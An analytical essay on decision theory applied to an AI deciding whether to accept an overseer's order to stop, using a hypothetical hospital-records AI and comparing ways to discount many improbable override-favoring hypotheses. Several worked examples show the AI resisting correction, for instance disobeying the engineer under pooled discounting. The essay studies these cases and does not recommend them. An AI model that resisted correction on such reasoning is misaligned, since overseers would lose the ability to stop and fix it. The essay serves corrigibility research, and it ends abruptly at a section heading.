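# Many Negligible Reasons for an AI to Resist Correction: Discounting Them Separately or Together

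## Why tiny probabilities matter when an AI decides whether to accept correction

In AI safety, correction means that an overseer stops, changes or retrains an AI system. The AI can accept correction or resist it, for instance by continuing its task or disabling its off switch. Developers generally want it to accept, because correction is how they fix an AI whose aims or beliefs have gone wrong. But an AI that chooses actions by their consequences can nearly always think of some way accepting might turn out badly.

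Suppose an AI is moving a hospital's patient records to a new database, and the engineer in charge tells it to stop halfway. The engineer almost certainly has a good reason, but the AI can imagine ways that stopping would be a disaster. An intruder may have stolen the engineer's password and sent the order. Or the half-finished transfer may scramble the drug doses, with nobody noticing until patients die. Both hypotheses are very improbable, but they are override-favoring, meaning that if either were true, resisting correction would turn out much better than accepting it.

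What to do about improbable possibilities with very high stakes is an old problem in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Most of that literature is about people: gamblers, donors, a philosopher in a dark alley. Applying its arguments to an AI under an order to stop is a further step, and it assumes an AI that weighs outcomes as the theory describes. (Some developers publish rules that rank accepting correction above an AI's other aims, and an AI that followed such a rule strictly would have nothing to weigh.)

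### The comparison the AI makes

Expected utility theory is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is compared with the alternatives. To get the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

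EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × u(o)

Here A is the action and o ranges over its possible outcomes. Under the theory, an agent should take the action with the highest total.

For the hospital AI, we can set the value of accepting correction at zero and measure resisting against it. If the order is what it seems to be, resisting is 10 units worse than accepting. If the story about scrambled doses is true, resisting is 10,000 units better. The AI gives that story a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the expected gain from resisting is 10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 units. The expected loss is almost 10 units, far more than the gain, so the AI should accept.

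In general, with a probability p that the story is true, a gain G if it is and a cost C if it is not, the AI should resist when

p × G > (1 − p) × C

This condition puts no limit on G. If 10 million units were at stake in the story instead of 10,000, the expected gain would be 100 units and the verdict would change, even though the story would be no more likely. The verdict changes when the stakes reach a little under a million units.

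Smith points out in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* that the theory has no way to set such a remote possibility aside, because every outcome with a nonzero probability enters the sum and can decide the result if its utility is large enough.

The usual defense of expected utility theory is that over many choices, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected one. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, argues that this defense fails when probabilities are tiny. If an outcome is so unlikely that it will almost certainly never occur across all an agent's choices, ignoring it is almost certainly the better policy in the long run. The theory's other main support is a set of axioms about consistent preference, which do not depend on long runs.

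### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case of a tiny probability dominating a decision began as a problem about AI. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for extremely large numbers. Even 3^^^3, which has one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) more than 7.6 trillion layers high.

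The difficulty comes from how an ideal reasoner might assign probabilities. A standard formal version of Occam's razor gives lower probability to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them. But a short program can describe a number as large as 3^^^^3, so a threat can involve enormously more lives while its description hardly gets longer. Its probability therefore never gets small enough to offset the number of lives.

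Yudkowsky observed that a person would dismiss the mugger. An AI built to calculate a probability for every hypothesis would lack that instinct unless its designers supplied it. Without it, the AI's actions would depend on any slight imbalance among the vast, improbable scenarios, which he doubted would cancel exactly. He acknowledged that he offered no solution.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer with specific numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, which Pascal values at one happy day of life. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay him in happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Pascal would break even on a promise of 10 quadrillion days, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. The expected return is then 100 happy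 days for the one Pascal gives up. He does not object to the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

The order to stop is closer to a variant that Smith describes, where the harm comes from refusing. A stranger says he can order a nuclear strike and will do so unless he gets the wallet. If the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a billion and the strike would kill several billion people, keeping the wallet means several expected deaths. Lowering the probability to one in a hundred billion does not settle the matter, because counting the survivors' suffering or the people who would never be born can raise the stakes to match.

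The hospital AI can face the same calculation even if nobody threatens it, because it can imagine consequences on its own. It will think of a story with high enough stakes sooner than most muggers would.

### Fanaticism

Some philosophers accept the mugger's conclusion, or at least the principle behind it, which is called fanaticism. On this view, any probability of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a sure modest good if the outcome is good enough. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines the view by comparing two lotteries. One gives a value v for certain. The other gives a larger value V with some tiny probability ε and nothing otherwise. Fanaticism holds that for every ε above zero and every v, some finite V makes the second lottery better.

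Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000. Spending it on malaria nets would certainly save one life. Spending it on research into computing with an exotic form of matter would have perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. The research has the higher expected value, and it still would if the number of future lives were finite but large enough. Wilkinson admits that favoring the research goes against his own intuition.

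He defends the view anyway, partly because he distrusts the intuition, since people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors are as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, and subjects in another experiment would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences, such as letting the ranking of two options depend on events in ancient Egypt that neither option affects.

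A simpler argument for it uses a series of small steps. In a case that Kosonen retells, the devil visits someone with one year left to live and offers ten years instead, with probability 0.999. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, which offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1 percent lower, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has about a 1 in 5 sextillion chance of an unimaginably long life, and dies shortly afterwards. Anyone who wants to avoid this outcome has to refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

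I find no easy answer to that argument in the case of a dying person, but the implications of fanaticism for correction are clear enough.

An AI that held the view would accept an order to stop only until it thought of a scenario with high enough stakes, however unlikely.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

The obvious remedy is to ignore such stories altogether. That proposal is older than expected utility theory and came from a gambling puzzle now called the St. Petersburg game. In its standard form, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is one coin if heads comes on the first toss, and it doubles with each additional toss. Every possible length of the game adds half a coin to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

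Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the original version of the St. Petersburg game with a die, wrote in a 1714 letter that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they promise a great deal (English translation in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, 2013). Neugebauer (2010) recounts in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* that Nicolaus's uncle Jakob had already called an event morally impossible when its probability was too small to matter. Jakob had also wanted magistrates to set this threshold for the courts.

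People seem to behave roughly as the Bernoullis supposed. Neugebauer asked volunteers to price versions of the game that ended after different numbers of tosses, and adding prizes with a chance below 1 in 16 did not change what they would pay. But this is evidence only of what people usually do, and the examples of the jurors and the uninsured suggest that the habit can be a bad one.

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) gives the modern statement of the view that an agent should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities attached to them. Because the rule applies however large the utility is, Pascal's mugger gains nothing by promising more once the probability that he will keep his promise falls below the threshold.

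Where the line should go is another matter. The discounting threshold is the probability below which an agent treats a possibility as having probability zero, and Kosonen collects several proposals:

- The naturalist Buffon, in the 18th century, chose 1 in 10,000. That was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore.
- Condorcet, a mathematician of the same period, chose 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, and he thought that nobody would lose sleep over it.
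- Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and holds that the choice is subjective within reason.

Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times higher than Monton's, so the choice between them matters. The probability that the mugger in the alley is telling the truth, 1 in 10 quadrillion, is below all three thresholds. The stranger's story about the nuclear strike, at one in a billion, is above only Monton's. The hospital AI's story, at 1 in 100,000, is above Monton's and Condorcet's but below Buffon's.

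Whatever the threshold, a chance just above it can still outweigh any sure good if its stakes are high enough, so Kosonen concludes that no threshold rules out all the objectionable choices without also ruling out acceptable ones. Smith is less worried about choosing the number. He thinks the threshold can be an input to the theory, set by asking which preferences seem rational. An AI's designer could do the same, choosing a threshold high enough that far-fetched scenarios no longer determine whether the AI stops.

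### One mugger or many

A threshold excludes a single story with enormous stakes if the story is improbable enough. But the hospital AI may have hundreds of stories, and none of them needs enormous stakes to cause a problem.

In the original figures, a story has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true, and resisting gains 10,000 units if it is true and loses 10 units if it is not. One such story adds 0.1 units to the case for resisting, so even an AI with no threshold would accept correction. A hundred different stories like this, no two of which can be true together, are enough to make it resist. A cap on utilities, which some economists favor as a way to prevent fanaticism, would not obviously help, because 10,000 units is not an extremely large amount.

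In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), a mugger exploits something similar. Pascal assigns lower probabilities to larger promises, so the expected value of the mugger's offer is close to nothing. The mugger then brings in his boss, who says that if he was going to promise x days of bliss, 2^x others like him are silently promising the same. The total expected value now grows without limit as x increases. The hospital AI faces only a finite number of stories, but there too the total grows because there are more offers, not because any one offer is larger.

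The outcome depends on whether the AI applies the threshold to each story separately or to all of them together. At Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the AI would ignore every story if it considered them separately. But the chance that at least one of several hundred stories is true could be several in a thousand, which is well above the threshold.

*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) shows how badly an agent can go wrong by considering each outcome separately. In one game, a player receives K dollars, where K is a whole number drawn at random from −1 up to some large N. If there are 100,000 possible numbers, one costs the player a dollar, one pays nothing, and the rest pay about $50,000 on average. The game is clearly worth playing, but each outcome has a probability of only 1 in 100,000, so an agent who treats each of those probabilities as zero has no outcomes left to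 consider.

Bernoulli was unsure whether to discount small probabilities separately or together. In 1728 he imagined a man who will not pay 20 coins for the St. Petersburg game because he is sure of winning less, and so treats the prizes of 32 coins and upward as impossible. Bernoulli first added up the chances of those prizes, got 1 in 32, and inferred that the man ignores any probability up to that size. He then wondered whether it would be better to consider each prize separately, in which case the man ignores only probabilities below 1 in 32. The 16-coin prize has a chance of exactly 1 in 32, so the man ignores it under the first method but counts it under the second, which raises the value of the game from 2 coins to 2½.

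The difference was only half a coin for Bernoulli's gambler, but for the hospital AI it may determine whether the engineer can stop the transfer. Should the AI compare the probability of each hypothesis that favors an override with the threshold separately, or the probability that at least one of them is true?

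## Counting rare reasons one by one or together

Comparing the two methods takes a fuller set of figures than the single story about scrambled doses supplied, so suppose the following about the hospital AI:

- Its discounting threshold is 1 in 100,000.
- It has thought of 200 override-favoring hypotheses. No two of them can be true together, and each has a probability of 1 in a million.
- If one of them is true, resisting correction turns out 1,000,000 units better than accepting it.
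- If none of them is true, resisting turns out 50 units worse.

The list leaves out any hypothesis on which resisting would be a disaster, so for the moment everything improbable points the same way.

Under separate discounting, the AI compares each hypothesis with the threshold on its own. One in a million is a tenth of the threshold, so the AI treats each of the 200 hypotheses as having probability zero. That leaves the case where none of them is true. Resisting loses 50 units in that case, so the AI accepts the order to stop.

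Under pooling, the AI compares the threshold with the probability of a disjunction, which is the statement that at least one of several hypotheses is true. Since no two of the 200 can be true together, their probabilities simply add up (if they overlapped, the total would be smaller). The sum is 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times the threshold. The AI therefore counts the disjunction, and the value of resisting is

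(1/5,000 × 1,000,000) − (4,999/5,000 × 50) ≈ 200 − 50 = +150 units.

This time the AI resists.

An AI with no threshold would also arrive at +150, since each hypothesis adds one unit and 50 of them are enough to offset the loss. But pooling differs from having no threshold, because a pooling AI would ignore nine such hypotheses even if each put a billion units at stake. Their combined probability is 9 in a million, just below the threshold. A tenth hypothesis brings the total up to the threshold, so the AI must then count all ten.

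### Naive discounting

Kosonen calls the simplest one-by-one rule naive discounting. Once the agent has struck out every outcome below the threshold, the remaining probabilities no longer add up to one. The agent therefore scales them up before calculating the expected utility, which amounts to supposing that none of the struck-out outcomes will happen. Smith writes the result as

DEU(A) = Σ P(o | A and φ) × u(o)

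where φ is that supposition. In the example, the case where no hypothesis is true starts with a probability of 0.9998. Scaling raises it to 1, so resisting is worth exactly −50 units.

Smith presents this as a rule about what an agent may ignore, and leaves open whether counting everything would also be rational. On that reading, the hospital AI could rationally accept the order or resist it. A designer who wants the AI to stop every time needs the stricter version that Monton defends, which requires an agent to ignore anything below the threshold.

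An AI can also leave an outcome out of its calculation without forgetting it. If the AI learned that one of the 200 hypotheses was true, but not which, the probability of each would rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 200. An AI that had deleted the hypotheses couldn't make this update. This is one reason Smith wants the agent to discount outcomes in the decision rule and not earlier, when it lists the possible outcomes.

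Kosonen objects that naive discounting ignores very small chances of gain even when taking them sacrifices nothing. It ranks a prospect that pays $1,000,000 in one very improbable state, and nothing otherwise, as equal to a prospect that never pays anything. Yet the first cannot turn out worse and might turn out far better.

The obvious fix is to let the ignored outcomes break ties. But then one negligible hypothesis would be enough to make an AI resist whenever it would otherwise lose nothing by resisting. The fix also doesn't fully work. Suppose the threshold is 3 percent and two prospects each pay $10 in one state with probability 49 percent and nothing in another with the same probability. In the two remaining states, each with probability 1 percent, prospect B pays $100, while prospect A pays $100 in one and only $10 in the other. B is never worse than A. But once the agent ignores the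 chance of $100, A has a 50 in 99 chance of $10, worth about $5.05, and B has a 49 in 98 chance, worth $5. These values aren't tied, so the agent picks A.

### The disjunction problem

A different weakness matters more for the 200 hypotheses. Smith describes a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, and both are equally harmful. So the chance of releasing blue asbestos is 1 in 20,000, as is the chance of releasing brown.

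With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, the homeowner may ignore the blue asbestos and also the brown. But ignoring both means ignoring asbestos altogether, and the chance of asbestos is 1 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. So drilling is permissible if "blue" and "brown" are listed as two outcomes, but impermissible if "asbestos" is listed as one and the harm is bad enough. This is the disjunction problem, in which several outcomes each fall below a threshold but their disjunction does not.

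Even a large risk can be divided into parts small enough to ignore. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) describes an unprotected visitor who has a 0.8 chance of catching a disease during an hour in a quarantine facility. Spread over 3,600 seconds, that is about 1 in 4,500 per second. The risk in each twenty-fifth of a second would fall below the hospital AI's threshold, so a visitor who applied that threshold to each slice separately would ignore the entire 0.8 chance of infection. Smith concludes that probability is the wrong measure for deciding what to ignore, and would use the abnormality of an outcome instead.

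Expected utility theory does not have this problem. When an agent splits an outcome in two, its probability splits as well, and the parts still add up to the original. The 200 hypotheses contribute 200 units to the value of resisting whether the agent counts them as one outcome (1,000,000 ÷ 5,000) or separately (200 × (1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000)).

The same holds when the merged outcomes differ in value, as long as the agent gives the merged outcome their average, weighted by how probable each is if one of them occurs:

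u(O₁ or … or Oₙ) = Σ P(Oᵢ | O₁ or … or Oₙ) × u(Oᵢ)

Multiplying both sides by the probability of the disjunction gives Σ P(Oᵢ) × u(Oᵢ), which is what the separate outcomes add to the sum. A threshold breaks this equality because two probabilities can each be rounded down to zero even when their total is not.

### Three rules for dividing outcomes

Someone who wants to keep a threshold could try to avoid the problem by setting one fixed way for an agent to divide up the outcomes.

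One proposal is to divide the reasons as finely as possible. A more detailed description contains more information, so it seems reasonable to trust it over a cruder one. This would decide the asbestos case in favor of drilling and the hospital case in favor of stopping.

But the ordinary outcomes can be divided just as easily, so the agent can end up like the player in Pruss's dollar game, with no outcomes left. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical pills, of which 10 are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. Someone has to decide whether to hand one to a friend with a headache, using a threshold of 1 in 5 million. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, with a probability of 1 in 10 million, the risk of poison drops out of the decision. Each of the 9,999,990 harmless pills should then be a separate outcome too, and those drop out for the same reason. The formula now requires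 the expected utility of handing over a pill, assuming that nobody hands over any pill. The result is undefined because that assumption contradicts the act being evaluated.

The hospital AI can get into the same state. Suppose the hospital has 200,000 patients, and the AI divides the case where no hypothesis is true according to which patient calls the pharmacy next. If all are equally likely to call, each version has a probability of about 1 in 200,000, which is below the threshold. The AI then ignores every outcome, including the overwhelmingly likely one in which the engineer had a good reason. Smith proves that this can always happen if possibilities can be divided without limit.

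In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) uses a relative threshold to prevent the collapse. The article defends moral theories that rank some considerations above others no matter how much of the lower-ranked ones is at stake, and these theories need a way to ignore tiny risks. Under a relative threshold, an agent ignores an outcome only if its probability is small compared with that of the action's most probable outcome. The agent therefore never ignores the most probable outcome and always has at least one outcome to use in its calculation.

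Suppose the hospital AI ignores any outcome less than 1/100,000 as probable as the most likely one. If it treats the ordinary case as a single outcome, each hypothesis is about a millionth as probable, so the AI ignores all 200 and accepts correction. If it divides the ordinary case by patient, the most likely outcome has a probability of 1 in 200,000. Each hypothesis is then a fifth as probable as that outcome, well above the threshold, so the AI ignores none of them and resists. The two results differ only because of a detail about telephone calls.

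The value of resisting, in units, varies with the description as follows:

| How the AI lists the outcomes | No threshold | Fixed threshold | Relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hypotheses, one ordinary case | +150 | −50 | −50 |
| One merged hypothesis, one ordinary case | +150 | +150 | +150 |
| 200 hypotheses, ordinary case divided by patient | +150 | undefined | +150 |
| One merged hypothesis, ordinary case divided by patient | +150 | +1,000,000 | +150 |

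The +1,000,000 arises because the merged hypothesis is the only outcome left above the fixed threshold, so the AI treats a 1 in 5,000 possibility as certain. A relative threshold can produce the same figure if the other outcomes are divided more finely. Smith shows that an agent can pick any outcome with a nonzero probability and divide the others until only the chosen one is left. For one of the 200 hypotheses, that would take about 100 billion versions of the ordinary case, which the rule allows.

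### Merging outcomes of equal value

Kosonen considers a rule that ignores irrelevant details, such as telephone calls, by counting two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Someone who does not care whether they win a dollar or eat an apple would treat the two as a single outcome and add their probabilities.

In the hospital example, the rule merges the versions of the ordinary case that differ only in who phones the pharmacy, because the AI does not care who does. It also merges the 200 hypotheses, because each makes resisting better by the same amount. Their combined probability is 1 in 5,000, so the AI resists.

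However, this depends on the gains being exactly equal. Suppose resisting gains 1,000,001 units on the first hypothesis, 1,000,002 on the second, and so on up to 1,000,200. The AI prefers each of these outcomes to the one before it, so it has to list them separately, and all 200 fall below the threshold again. The AI therefore accepts correction, even though every hypothesis favors resisting slightly more than before.

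Smith gets the same result from the poisoned pills. If each pill would kill one person, the rule merges them and forbids handing one over. If the first would kill one person, the second two, the third three and so on, the rule separates them and permits handing one over, even though more lives are at stake.

Kosonen concedes that the rule can also leave an agent with no outcomes to consider, when every level of utility is improbable. Lowering the threshold usually helps, but not if every outcome has a probability of zero, as when a perfectly sharp dart lands on a board where each point has a different value. Such cases are rare in practice, but small differences in value are common. Kosonen gives a more realistic example in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The chance that a pandemic destroys civilization between one and two in the afternoon on January 4, 2055, is tiny,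 and so is the chance for the next hour. Ignoring the whole risk because each hour's risk is tiny "would be mad". But merging outcomes of equal value may not prevent this, because every second before the catastrophe could add a little value to the world, so that no two dates have exactly the same value.

A natural repair is to merge outcomes whose values are close. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post that defends discounting, suggests a tolerance, such as 1,000 units or a factor of ten. The tolerance must be limited, because merging very different outcomes would make the agent vulnerable to the mugger again. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and an agent has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of ten million units and an equal chance of a single unit. Merging the two gives a 1 in 750,000 chance of about five million units on average. This chance is above the threshold, but nearly all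 of the value comes from the larger prize, which the agent had decided to ignore.

A tolerance of 1,000 units would easily group gains spaced one unit apart. If they were 150 units apart, no more than seven would fit within 1,000 units of one another, and their combined probability of seven in a million would still be below the hospital AI's threshold. The AI would ignore all 200 even though the largest gain was only about 3 percent above the smallest. A tolerance of a factor of ten works much better, because the gains would have to spread over more than 20 orders of magnitude before every group fell below the threshold. The post accepts failure only in an extreme case of this kind, with two million equally likely outcomes, each a hundred times as valuable as the one before.

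Merging by approximate value can be made to work for most lists of reasons an AI would plausibly draw up. But this doesn't justify discounting the reasons separately, because on those lists merging amounts to pooling them.

### The case for each method

The best argument for separate discounting is that it lets the AI judge each story on its merits. The AI had reason to dismiss the story of the stolen password because it was far-fetched, and 199 other far-fetched stories do not make it more believable. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that rational agents may ignore outlandish possibilities, since otherwise a swindler need only make the lie big enough. Pooling seems to let the swindler succeed by multiplying the offers instead, as the mugger's boss did. Anyone who wanted the hospital AI to keep running could supply it with 50 stories at one in a million each. Under separate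 discounting, adding more such stories would make no difference.

Discounting each story separately keeps an AI from building a case against stopping just by inventing more stories, which matters if it can generate them faster than its overseers can answer them. But this advantage over pooling depends partly on the pooling AI making a mistake in assigning probabilities. Before the AI thinks of any particular story, it should already allow some chance that stopping would be a disaster for reasons it has not thought of. A new story should usually take its probability from that reserve, so that writing out more stories leaves the total unchanged and gives a pooling AI no reason to change its mind. If the AI instead adds a fresh one in a million for every new story, the total grows, and enough stories could persuade it to resist.

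Separate discounting can also be manipulated. A swindler can combine the stories into a single claim, "at least one of these 200 things will happen", with a probability of 1 in 5,000. Someone who wants the AI to overlook a real danger can do the reverse and describe that danger in pieces.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* suggests another reason to discount separately. Evidence about very improbable outcomes is usually too coarse to determine their probabilities, which can justify treating those probabilities as zero. The hospital AI could hardly tell whether a story has a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. If all 200 stories had a probability of one in a billion, their total would be 1 in 5 million, well below the threshold.

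That is a good reason to distrust a total built from 200 guesses. Sometimes, though, the total is better known than its parts. The homeowner's evidence was about asbestos in general, and the chances for blue and brown came from dividing it. A hospital might have records showing that 1 in 5,000 interrupted transfers corrupts some drug's doses, but too few cases to estimate the rate for any particular drug. If the AI discounted each drug's risk separately, it would throw away good evidence because it had divided that evidence into pieces too small to check.

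The case for pooling is that the verdict should not depend on how the AI lists its reasons. When it replaces 200 lines with one, the patients in the hospital still face the same danger, and the engineer still has the same reasons for the order.

Pooling needs a rule for what to pool. If the AI pooled every possible outcome, the total probability would be 1 and the threshold would never exclude anything. Pruss considers ignoring possibilities only until their combined probability reaches the threshold, but that leaves open which ones to ignore. For a decision about correction, a more obvious choice is to pool all the hypotheses on which resisting would turn out much better. Dividing one of these hypotheses further doesn't change the total, as long as every part still favors resisting.

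If the reasons are discounted together, the AI disobeys the engineer even though the chance that it is wrong to do so is 4,999 in 5,000. Anyone who introduced a threshold to keep the AI correctable will find that hard to accept, and may prefer separate discounting simply because it gives the right answer here.

That answer looks more convincing when the 200 hypotheses are unrelated. Dismissing stories about stolen passwords, blackmailed engineers and solar storms one at a time seems sensible. But if each hypothesis names a different drug whose doses the interruption would scramble, dismissing them separately seems like a trick, because they are all versions of one fault. The probabilities and stakes are the same in both cases. An engineer who relies on separate discounting therefore needs the AI never to summarize its list as "some drug's doses will be wrong".

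## How likely it is that at least one hypothesis is true

The figure of 1 in 5,000 depends on the assumption that no two of the 200 hypotheses can be true together. In most real lists, some can. For example, an intruder who stole the engineer's password might also have tampered with the drug doses, which would make two of the AI's hypotheses true.

When hypotheses can overlap, their separate probabilities don't determine the probability of the disjunction, but they do limit it:

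max P(Hᵢ) ≤ P(H₁ or … or Hₙ) ≤ Σ P(Hᵢ)

The probability that at least one hypothesis is true can't be lower than the probability of the most likely hypothesis. It also can't be higher than the sum of all the hypotheses' probabilities, because that sum counts every case in which any of them is true, and counts a case more than once if several are true together. For the hospital AI, these limits are 1 in a million and 200 in a million. The discounting threshold of 10 in a million is between them, so the AI can't tell whether to take the hypotheses into account as a group until it knows how they are related.

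- If no two can be true together, the probability is the full sum, 0.0002.
- If they are independent, so that learning about some of them tells the AI nothing about the rest, the chance that all 200 are false is 0.999999²⁰⁰. The chance that at least one is true is therefore 1 − 0.999999²⁰⁰, or about 0.00019998. It falls slightly short of the sum because two or more might be true at once.
- If they are all true or all false together, the probability is 0.000001, the same as for a single hypothesis.

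The AI counts the pool in the first two cases and ignores it in the last. Independence makes almost no difference when probabilities are this small, but a strong tendency for the hypotheses to be true together can bring the total below the threshold.

### Stories with a shared premise

Such a tendency often arises because many stories start from the same assumption. Suppose all 200 require that the overseers have been compromised, and the AI gives that a probability of 5 in a million. The probability that at least one story is true is then at most 5 in a million, which is half the threshold. An AI that pools the stories would ignore the whole list, even if it grew to two million such stories.

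Each story can have a probability of 1 in a million only if it has a 1 in 5 chance of being true when the overseers are compromised. On average, 40 of the 200 would be true in that case. If the AI instead believes that no two stories can be true together, its estimates are inconsistent, because the 200 probabilities can then add up to at most 5 in a million, or an average of 1 in 40 million each. An AI that estimated each story in isolation could easily miss the inconsistency.

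A character in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue makes a similar point about magic. He says that two scenarios that bend the laws of nature are not independent, even if they bend them in different ways.

A premise's probability limits the combined probability of only the stories that require that premise. If 190 stories require compromised overseers and the other ten do not, the upper limit rises to 5 + 10 = 15 in a million, and the AI may have to take the pooled stories into account. A second premise, also with a probability of 5 in a million and incompatible with the first, could bring the total exactly to the threshold. When the list is long, the AI may learn more from counting premises than stories.

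### Gains that overlap

The earlier calculation multiplied each hypothesis's probability by its gain of 1,000,000 units and added the results. That works if no two hypotheses can be true together, but otherwise the sum may count the same gain twice. For example, an interrupted transfer might endanger the same patients through both scrambled doses and missing allergy records, but finishing the transfer would save them only once.

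To avoid this, the AI has to work out what resisting would gain under each combination of true and false hypotheses. Suppose that resisting gains the same 1,000,000 units whether one or many of the stories about compromised overseers are true. The expected gain is then 5 units (1,000,000 × 5 ÷ 1,000,000), where simple addition would give 200. Subtracting the expected loss of almost 50 units leaves about −45, so even an AI with no threshold would accept correction.

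But gains can also add up, for instance if each story concerns a different ward. The expected gain is then 200 units in every case, because dependence between the stories doesn't change how many are true on average. With the shared premise, the AI has a 5 in a million chance of a gain, and that gain averages 40 million units.

| How the 200 hypotheses are related | Chance that at least one is true | Value of resisting with no threshold, if the gain is the same however many are true | Value of resisting with no threshold, if gains accumulate | Does a pooling AI count them? |
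|---|---|---|---|---|
| No two true together | 0.0002 | +150 | +150 | Yes |
| Independent | 0.00019998 | +150 | +150 | Yes |
| Shared premise, independent given that premise | 0.000005 | −45 | +150 | No |
| All true or all false together | 0.000001 | −49 | +150 | No |

The probability that at least one hypothesis is true, which a pooling AI compares with its threshold, can be very small even when the expected gain is large enough to determine the decision.

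### The Boss's offer

Hiller and Hasan's mugger, who brings in his boss when Pascal won't pay, takes this to its extreme. Before the Boss appears, Pascal has said that if the mugger promises x days of bliss, the chance that he will deliver is

1 ÷ (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

For one day, this is about one in a billion. Pascal doesn't know what the mugger will promise, so he gives a promise of n days a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. To get the expected value of the offer, he multiplies the number of days by both probabilities and adds up the results for every possible n:

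Σ n ÷ (2ⁿ × 10⁶ × (n + 1,000))

This comes to about two billionths of a day, so Pascal keeps his wallet. (Hiller and Hasan give one billionth, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The Boss then adds 2ⁿ silent muggers to a promise of n days. Each of them is as likely to deliver as the first, so Pascal has to multiply every term by 2ⁿ. This cancels the 2ⁿ in the denominator and leaves

Σ n ÷ (10⁶ × (n + 1,000)).

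The terms of this sum grow. The first is about a billionth, the thousandth is half a millionth, and later ones approach a full millionth. The total of endlessly many such terms passes any finite number, so the offer has no finite expected value. Pascal protests that the Boss's story is crazy and gives it a probability of one in 1,000 quadrillion. Dividing every term by 1,000 quadrillion still leaves a sum with no limit, though it now takes about a trillion trillion terms to reach one expected day.

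Pascal then tries a steeper function, in which the chance of delivery falls as fast as the number of muggers rises, and this reduces the total to almost nothing. The mugger calls the change ad hoc, since Pascal was content with the first function until he saw what it implied. He also hints that the Boss has other, more impressive powers, each of which might force Pascal to change his function again.

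A threshold applied to the pool handles this better than Pascal does. None of the extra muggers can pay unless the Boss's story is true, so the chance that at least one of them will pay is at most one in 1,000 quadrillion. This is below every threshold mentioned so far, including Monton's. If the pool's probability were above the threshold, Pascal would have to count a gain with no finite average, and any finite price would be worth paying.

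The hospital AI's 200 stories can't produce an infinite total expected gain, but an AI that wrote stories by a rule could make the total grow without limit. Suppose the first story has a probability of 1 in 2 million and a gain of 2 million units, and each later story is half as likely with twice the gain. Each story adds one unit to the expected gain, so about 50 of them would offset the loss from resisting. If no two stories can be true together, their combined probability never reaches 1 in a million, however many the AI writes. An AI with no threshold would eventually resist, while one that pooled its hypotheses would keep accepting correction.

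### Mistakes in drawing up the list

All this assumes that the list is sound. An AI can get the total wrong before it adds anything up, and the simplest way is to enter one story under two descriptions. "An intruder sent the order" and "the order came from a stolen account" may describe the same event. The general rule for two hypotheses is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

and if A and B are the same event, the last term removes one of them altogether. If the 200 lines describe only nine different stories, the pool falls below the threshold.

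The problem is worse when the stories come from someone who wants the AI to resist. Whether hearing a story makes it more likely to be true depends on who would tell it. Hiller and Hasan observe that a being with vast powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's request for it is evidence against his claim to have such powers. Similarly, a person who knew that stopping the transfer would harm patients would probably telephone the hospital rather than message the AI. If such a message is half as likely when the story is true as when it is false, receiving it should lower the story's probability from 1 in a million to about 1 in 2 million. Fifty stories from the same sender also share the premise that the sender is honest and well informed, which limits the probability that at least one is true.

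The shared element may also be a mistake in the AI's reasoning. Random errors in 200 separate estimates would partly cancel out, but an error common to all of them would not. For example, the AI might assume that an interrupted transfer leaves the hospital without usable records, when in fact the old database stays online until the end. If every hypothesis rests on that assumption, correcting it eliminates them all. But the AI would have to be more than 95 percent sure that the assumption was false before the total fell from 200 in a million to below the threshold of 10 in a million. The order to stop might be a sign that the engineer has noticed such an error, so an AI that estimated its 200 probabilities before the order arrived would need to revise them.

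Leaving stories out has the opposite effect. If the list alone falls just short of the threshold, the reserve for unimagined disasters can determine whether the AI counts the pool, but the AI has little basis for choosing the size of that reserve.

### How people judge a disjunction

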